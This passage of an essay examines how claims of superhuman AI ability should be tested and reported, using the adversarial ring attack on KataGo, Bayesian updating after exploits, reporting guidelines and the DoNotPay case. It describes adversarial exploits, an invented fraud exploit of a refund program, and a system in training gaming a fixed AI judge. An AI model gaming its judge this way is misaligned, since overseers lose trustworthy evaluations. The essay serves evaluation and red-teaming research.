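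Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Some networks, for instance, label certain meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle". The label seems less absurd given that the network has to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from similar labels, they agreed with the network more often than they would have by chance.

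KataGo's failure seems to come from a gap in what it learned rather than from the conditions of the test. If it misevaluated rings of stones only because it had too little time, more search should have fixed the problem, but it still chose losing moves with a billion visits. It also evaluates similar positions correctly when somebody edits the board to break the ring.

The gap in KataGo's ability is small, though. If David Wu's explanation is right, KataGo miscounts a group's liberties only when the group forms a large ring, which very rarely happens in ordinary games.

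The comparison also requires an accurate view of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging a machine against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. Someone who takes the exploit against KataGo as proof of a stupidity unique to machines, without asking what a similar search for weaknesses would find in people, may be making this mistake.

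### What the discovery is evidence about

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, can show how much an exploit should change a particular belief. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The same exploit has very different effects on different claims. If no human could beat KataGo, Pelrine could not have won. His wins therefore reduce the probability of that claim to zero, however confident someone was in it beforehand.

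For the claim that KataGo beats champions in ordinary play, the fraction is close to one. Suppose someone is 99% sure of this claim, and thinks that a long search would find an exploit with a probability of 80% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. After hearing about the exploit, that person should be

0.99 × 0.80 / (0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 98.9%

sure of it. The change is tiny because strong programs and weak ones alike were likely to have some exploit.

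Researchers had good reason to expect an exploit, because Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument, which they apply even to human vision, that any classifier that makes some mistakes on ordinary noisy images must have adversarial examples. Most of the information therefore comes from the exploit's details rather than from the fact that it exists.

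One of those details is how much computing it took to find the exploit. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack. Self-play should already have exposed its easily found weaknesses, since a program that plays itself millions of times has many chances to punish its own mistakes. An attack that took as much computing as KataGo's whole training would have fitted that expectation, but this one took only a small fraction as much, so it should lower confidence in self-play as a protection against attack.

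How easily people can use the exploit matters too. The essay's author at first assumed that the adversary must be a strong Go player and that no human could copy its wins. Both assumptions were wrong. KataGo is safe against unaided people if only another program can exploit its weakness, but not if a strong amateur can learn the exploit from game records.

Testing an exploit on other programs helps to locate its cause. The critic in the dispute suggested that the attack revealed a problem with one program and said little about Go programs in general, but withdrew the point after a member of Wang and colleagues' team described the adversary's wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. That was sensible, because programs from other teams would probably not share an isolated programming mistake by KataGo's developers. They are much more likely to share a weakness that comes from the training method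 or the type of network.

### Updating after a repair

The essay also asks whether KataGo almost understood groups of stones, apart from one or two bugs that more training could remove, or had so many misjudgements that attackers would always find another. Attacks on repaired versions provide evidence about which is true.

As an example, suppose that an observer sees two possibilities when the first exploit appears. The flaw may be an isolated defect, which training on examples will remove. Or it may belong to a class of related flaws, so that blocking one version leaves others open. The observer gives the class a prior probability of 30%. Developers then repair the program, and attackers train a new adversary against it. The observer thinks the new attack has a 90% chance of success if the flaw is a class and 20% if it is isolated. If the attack succeeds, the probability of a class becomes

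0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

The observer should now think a class of defects is about twice as likely as an isolated one. A failed search would also be informative, but only if the attackers had searched thoroughly. Suppose a brief, low-effort search has only a 30% chance of success against a class and 10% against an isolated defect. The table shows the results for three priors.

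| Prior probability of a class | After a successful thorough attack | After a failed thorough attack | After a failed cheap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 1% | 8% |
| 30% | 66% | 5% | 25% |
| 60% | 87% | 16% | 54% |

A quick attack that fails barely changes the probability that a flaw remains. A developer who repairs a program, tries a few quick attacks and announces that the flaw is gone has therefore provided little evidence. Rerunning the old adversary against the repaired program provides even less.

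Repeated successes add up, but more slowly if the attacks are related. If a second repair also failed and the observer treated the two attacks as independent, applying the same 90% and 20% again would raise the probability of a class from 66% to 90%. But the second set of attackers may start from the first adversary and use the same software, which makes their success less surprising even if the flaws are separate. With probabilities of 95% and 60% for the second attack, the probability of a class would rise only to 75%.

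In KataGo's case, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that new forms of the ring attack, which look like nearly the same trick to a human player, beat all three kinds of repair. Even allowing for the adversaries' shared origins, this is strong evidence for a class of ring-related flaws. The evidence for a much wider range of unrelated flaws is weaker, because the same research found one other effective attack on the repaired network, the gift attack, and it worked poorly against deep search.

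Go programs have also had isolated weaknesses. A member of Wang and colleagues' team mentioned two that were once widespread, ladders and a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Developers added specific countermeasures, and players can no longer use either weakness to beat programs like KataGo consistently. An observer in 2022 could reasonably have predicted that developers would counter the ring attack in the same way, but would since have had to abandon that prediction.

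### Which other tasks the update should reach

People tend to judge machines as they judge each other. Canaan and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's observation that people infer general competence from a good performance. A person who plays Go better than anyone else can surely manage a slightly different board or play a decent game of chess, but many Go programs can do neither without further training.

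When KataGo lets a huge group of stones die, that doesn't show that its other moves are bad, because skills that go together in people needn't go together in programs. A person who let such a group die without noticing would almost certainly be a beginner, since human Go players learn to see such dangers long before they become strong. Firestone mentions an older question-answering system that beat champion quiz players and yet placed Toronto in the United States. The error showed an odd gap in the system's knowledge, but it didn't mean that its correct answers were lucky guesses.

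An exploit should therefore change beliefs about another task to the extent that both tasks depend on whatever caused the failure. For KataGo, the nearest such task is analysing other people's games. Nobody in those games is trying to fool the program, but it may badly misjudge a position that contains a large ring of stones. A student should distrust its advice about that position but can still trust it about most others. A player choosing between KataGo and another program that learned by self-play should assume that the other program may share the weakness until somebody has tested it.

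The KataGo exploit is weaker evidence about chess engines, since the mistake involves a shape that doesn't exist in chess. But chess engines may still make mistakes that arise in the same way, because a learned rule that is right in nearly every training example can be wrong in cases that training rarely includes. The same problem could affect an image classifier or a medical program, and Wang and colleagues argue that success against a target as hard as KataGo suggests that many other systems are vulnerable.

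Their argument gives good grounds for expecting hidden weaknesses elsewhere, but almost no information about how common or harmful those weaknesses are. Someone who hears about the ring attack should be more willing to pay for a search for failures in a program that reads X-rays, but the attack is no reason to lower an estimate of the program's accuracy on ordinary patients from, say, 94% to 90%. Finding out whether its accuracy is that low would require tests on X-rays.

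### When an exploit decides the matter

Once a system is in use, how much an exploit matters depends on who can trigger it, what they gain, and how often they can repeat it before somebody stops them. The same flaw may hardly matter in a program used for practice but be ruinous in one that plays for money.

An invented example shows how an exploit can reverse a decision. A shop receives a million refund claims a year. Human clerks wrongly pay one claim in 1,000, at £1,000 each, which costs £1 million. A program wrongly pays only one in 100,000, which costs £10,000. Then somebody finds wording that makes the program approve a false claim 90% of the time, and submits 2,000 such claims before the shop notices. The fraud costs £1.8 million, so the program is now more expensive than the clerks. Yet its accuracy would still look excellent, because it handled more than 99.8% of the year's claims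 correctly.

If the shop had noticed after 500 claims, the fraud would have cost £450,000, and the program would still have been much cheaper than the clerks. The break-even point is 1,100 claims. A limit on payments or a quick human check can therefore matter more than whether the exploit exists. The comparison should also include fraud against the clerks. A story that fools one clerk may not fool the next, and clerks warn each other, but every copy of a program has the same flaw until its developer repairs it.

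Fairness has little bearing on such decisions. The shop loses the same amount whether a fraudster's computer made millions of queries to find the words that work or a teenager found them in an afternoon. The effort needed matters only because it affects how many people are likely to try.

An exploit can also be decisive when nobody intends any harm. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers often train one AI system by rewarding it whenever a second system, acting as judge, approves its work. If the judge stays fixed, the system in training has an enormous number of chances to find answers the judge overrates, much as KataGo's adversary had a million games against a frozen network. A judge that agrees with human experts on 99% of ordinary answers may then mostly reward answers from the other 1%.

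## How a claim of superhuman ability should be reported

A weakness that people can exploit in an AI system could ruin a shop that relies on it but may hardly matter to a student, so readers need enough detail about a system's results to judge them for their own purposes. Published results rarely include that detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards*. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time.

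Reports often give even less detail about the people in the comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that work with images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. People could get very different scores if they had ten minutes to study a chart instead of five seconds.

### What existing guidelines require

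Wei, Paskov and colleagues, who reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025, also published a checklist for designing and reporting them. It covers how testers choose and recruit people, whether the people and the model do the same task under comparable conditions, and how testers analyse and document the results. For example, a company that followed it would have to disclose that the physicians it tested could not consult references.

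Medicine has older reporting rules, which many journals ask researchers to follow. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for clinical trials of AI, requires researchers to report the system's version, the expertise its users need and how they interact with it. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and adds items on the data, bias and fairness. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers healthcare studies of language models and includes items on which model the researchers used and how they prompted it.

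The most detailed proposal for AI developers is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. If a developer uses a human baseline, the report has to describe the participants, how the testers recruited them, how they performed and how their test differed from the model's. It also has to give the number of test runs and a measure of uncertainty.

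STREAM has two further rules that would improve claims of superhuman ability. The developer has to say what evidence would show that its conclusions are wrong, and whether it registered those conditions in advance. The report also gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper, so readers don't have to search for it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports with these criteria. All three included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

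Governments have begun to publish guidance too. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to benchmark testing (NIST AI 800-2). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

*Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It says that human baselines should be statistically robust, and that evaluators who adjust a test while running it should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Without that record, a tester could try 20 prompts, report the best score and leave readers to assume it came from the first.

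### Whether the guidelines ask for the worst result

None of these guidelines appears to require developers to report the worst result found in a deliberate search for failures. STREAM's summary checklist includes representative statistics, such as the average and the maximum. Reporting the maximum makes sense when a developer wants to show that even a model's best attempt can't help build a weapon, but a claim that a system reliably beats people depends on its worst attempts. The international network's guide excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results from its scope.

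CONSORT-AI comes closer by requiring researchers to describe any analysis of the system's errors and how they identified those errors, or to justify not having done one. But an analysis of the errors that occurred in a trial can miss failures that nobody triggered.

NIST's draft says high-stakes risk assessments may focus on worst-case behaviour, and describes measuring it as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures alongside averages. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that, between early 2024 and late 2025, newer models became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

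The researchers also note that two systems with the same accuracy can need different precautions. A system's owner can give the failed tasks to someone else if the system always fails the same 30%, but can't know which results to check if it fails a different 30% each time. The tests they propose, which include repeated runs, reworded instructions and simulated technical faults, would reveal this difference. These tests are weaker than an adversarial search, because testers don't choose the rewordings based on what has already made the system fail.

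### The "robot lawyer" case

Guidelines are mostly voluntary, but a company that advertises its system as equal to a professional may break consumer protection law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service it called the world's first robot lawyer. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces rules against deceptive advertising, alleged in its *Complaint* that the company had neither tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer nor hired attorneys to check their quality and accuracy.

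According to the FTC, when a subscriber wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked only for a short phrase describing the incident, then produced a half-page letter demanding money. The company's website also displayed praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young writers.

DoNotPay agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued its final order in January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required the company to pay $193,000 and bars it from claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests or other evidence, based on professional expertise, that qualified people have produced objectively and by methods their profession accepts. In a letter to a member of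 the public, the FTC declined to also require disclaimers about possible mistakes.

The order requires DoNotPay to consider its evidence together with everything else that is relevant and reliable, so it can't rely on a favorable test and ignore an unfavorable one. For five years after it last makes a claim, the company must also keep any tests, studies or complaints that cast doubt on that claim. However, the order doesn't require the company to search for failures or publish the ones it finds.

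The order binds only DoNotPay, and a settlement isn't a court ruling on what the law requires. But Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that the FTC was applying the honest-business standards that every industry has to meet, rather than regulating AI as such. By that reasoning, a company that advertises a system as better than professionals should need evidence too. DoNotPay was an easy case because the company allegedly had no relevant tests. It is less clear what the FTC would decide about a company with a real benchmark result but a weak human baseline.

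### A form for reporting the claim

The existing guidelines cover most of what a reader needs, except for the worst known result and the search behind it. A short form can combine them:

| Line | What to write | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System and settings | Model or network, amount of search or reasoning, tools | One KataGo network played like a weak professional without search and far above any human with 512 playouts per move |
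| Task and rules | What counts as success, time limits, any handicap | Some headlines about KataGo's 2026 match left out its opponent's two-stone head start |
| Humans | Who they were, how many, their preparation, pay and tools | References raised physicians' accuracy from 22% to 36% in Microsoft's test |
| Average result | Score with a 95% interval, and the opponents or cases it covers | AlphaGo's 4–1 win was consistent with a win rate anywhere from 28% to 99% |
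| Worst known result | Lowest result against any opponent, group or type of input, with the sample size | A strong average can hide a repeatable way to win |
| Search for failures | Who searched, with what access and effort, and when they stopped | "No exploit found" may mean that nobody looked |
| Date and version | When the test took place, which version it used, how old the human results are | Developers repair programs, and people learn from them |

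The interval on the fourth line needs a short explanation of what it covers. NIST has published a statistical method that separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Suppose a system diagnoses 83% of 304 cases correctly. If those cases are a random sample of similar ones, the margin of error for similar cases is about

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 304) ≈ 0.042

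or 4 points. For those 304 cases alone, the only uncertainty is whether the system would give the same answers again. Neither interval covers patients of a different kind, such as healthy people.

A headline has no room for all seven lines of the form, but it can name the task and the people the AI was compared with. "AI beats generalists at diagnosing difficult cases" is still short, and it is much harder to misunderstand than "AI beats doctors". Reuel and colleagues address a similar problem by presenting the same record in one version for researchers and another for other readers. The claim about the Generals.io program already includes its standings, ratings and opponents. The program's developers could complete most of the form without running a new experiment, but they would have to write "none reported" for attempts to train an opponent to exploit the finished program.

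### Why "no exploit found" needs the search effort

A failed search for an attack can be misleading. If Wang and colleagues had stopped training their ring-capturing adversary 40% of the way through, they could have truthfully reported finding no effective attack on KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. The finished adversary won nearly every game at that setting.

For a trained adversary, the form should give the computing used, in total and as a share of the computing used to train the system. For human testers, it should give the number of people, their skill and the hours they spent. Twenty amateurs who each play one game are likely to find different things from one expert who studies the program for a month, though the total time may be similar.

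Testers' access to the system matters as much as their effort. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its move probabilities. Someone who can only play complete games learns much less from each attempt. A developer that lets testers use only the public version should say so, because an attacker who steals a copy or trains a close imitation could search for weaknesses more efficiently than those testers.

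Readers can use the stopping rule to judge whether the search ended for a good reason. Testers often stop when an attack no longer improves, but KataGo's original adversary succeeded against deep search only after a long stall. A failed search is easier to interpret if its budget was fixed in advance, because the result then means that this method did not succeed with this much computing.

Stopping at the first apparent success causes the opposite error. Suppose a team tries 20 unrelated attacks, each of which would win 20% of its games in the long run, and plays ten games with each. An attack has about a 3.3% chance of winning at least five of its ten games by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

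1 − (1 − 0.033)²⁰ ≈ 49%

A team that reported only its best attack would make the system look much weaker than it is. The team should repeat that attack in new games and report how many others it tried.

### The form for KataGo, Cepheus and MAI-DxO

| Line | KataGo | Cepheus | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and settings | 2022 network, 4,096 visits per move | Fixed strategy after 1,579 rounds of training | One language model playing a panel of five doctors |
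| Task and rules | Full-board Go under computer scoring rules | Two-player limit hold'em | Diagnosing 304 published cases by asking a simulated gatekeeper for information |
| Humans | Rated professionals, compared indirectly; result of a direct match unknown | Visitors to its website; result against top professionals unknown | Generalists working alone with references; result for suitable specialists unknown |
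| Average result | More than 600 rating points above the best human, even with only 512 playouts; could be off by a few hundred | Won 87 mbb per hand from the top fifth of regular players | 83%, give or take about 4 points, against 36% for the physicians |
| Worst known result | Lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to a trained adversary (interval 96–98%) | Loses at most 0.986 mbb per hand on average to any opponent | Unknown for particular patient groups; false alarm rate in healthy people unknown |
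| Search for failures | Trained adversary that could query the network, using 10–14% as much computing as KataGo's training; succeeded | None needed, because the calculation covers every strategy | No deliberate search reported |
| Date and version | Network from 2022; later versions include repairs | Strategy from 2014 | Results published in October 2026 |

The three forms support very different claims. KataGo's form supports "stronger than any human in ordinary games of Go at this setting, but beatable by anyone who can carry out a known attack". The second half is needed because many readers would otherwise take "stronger than any human" to mean that no human can win.

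The strongest evidence for Cepheus is its worst-case result, which justifies the claim that no human, however well prepared, can expect to win more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand against it. The comparison with human players is much weaker evidence, because the players were website visitors who chose to take part and may not have included the best. How much Cepheus would win against a leading specialist is unknown.

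MAI-DxO's form has a large, fairly precise average result and a blank line for the worst case. A hospital could reasonably use the average to decide that the system deserves a trial, but not that it is safe without supervision. The blank line makes this limit easier to see than a headline score does.

The entries on the form would differ for other poker programs. For Libratus, the search line would list its four human opponents and the developers' nightly repairs, and the worst-case line would record that the complete program's exploitability is unknown.

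### Objections to stricter reporting

The form for superhuman claims should add little work to a crowded release schedule, because it records what the developer has already done, and "no search" is an acceptable answer. Developers may still object to the extra work. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that checklists are burdensome to fill in and that developers have not widely adopted them, so they extract most of their records automatically from published material and accept incomplete ones. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences.

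The search can take a lot of computing. The original adversary against KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days to train. But only somebody who claims that people can't beat a system needs this evidence, and smaller systems usually take less computing to search. The Generals.io program trained for seven days on four graphics processors, or 28 GPU-days. A search with a tenth of that computing would take less than three GPU-days. Even if it found nothing, readers would know how thorough the search had been.

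A more serious problem is that honest reporting can make a system look worse. A developer who searches for exploits and finds one has to report a failure, while a competitor who never searches has none to report. Readers can reduce this advantage by treating a blank line in the report as unknown instead of as a good result. Journals and large buyers could also refuse claims of unbeatable performance that come without a search. The DoNotPay case is a useful precedent, because the lack of testing was part of the allegation against the company.

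Publishing an exploit can also help attackers. In Go, this means some lost games, but a published method of getting false refunds could cost a shop a lot of money. For a similar problem, STREAM recommends leaving hazardous details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. The same arrangement would work for exploits. The public form needs to include the success rate, the effort and the access, but not the exact wording or sequence of moves that makes the system fail.

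Secrecy can also make repairs less thorough. After Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, Go players online found more examples of it, which KataGo's developer added to the program's training. If nobody outside the original team had known the method, the repair would probably have covered fewer variations. For most systems, a sensible compromise is to tell the developer first, allow a fixed time for repairs and then publish the method. A flaw that nobody can repair and that would cause serious harm may have to stay secret for longer.

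The form does not require a system to be unexploitable before it can be called superhuman, and a poor worst-case result does not rule out a claim about average performance. Some complain that the form holds machines to a standard no human could meet, which would be a good objection if it did require this. No chess champion has faced an opponent trained on millions of games against an exact copy of them, and experiments have found exploitable habits in ordinary people. In practical comparisons, testers should also report where people do worst. If a diagnostic program misses half the cases of a rare disease, a hospital needs to know whether its physicians miss a third of them or nine-tenths.

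People may also underestimate a system because it lacks the label. A government that waited for KataGo to become unexploitable before calling it superhuman would have overlooked years in which the program was stronger than every professional at ordinary play. The same mistake could do far more harm with a system that helps people attack computer networks. If such a system fails on 80% of its attempts to break into a target, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times still has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of getting in.

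This is a reason to keep the lines of the form separate instead of combining them into one verdict. A security agency should look at the best the system can achieve, as STREAM's use of the maximum allows, and add that figure to the form if the developer left it out. A customer choosing an assistant for routine work will usually care most about the average result. Someone who connects the system to a bank account needs to know the worst result found and how much effort it took to find it.
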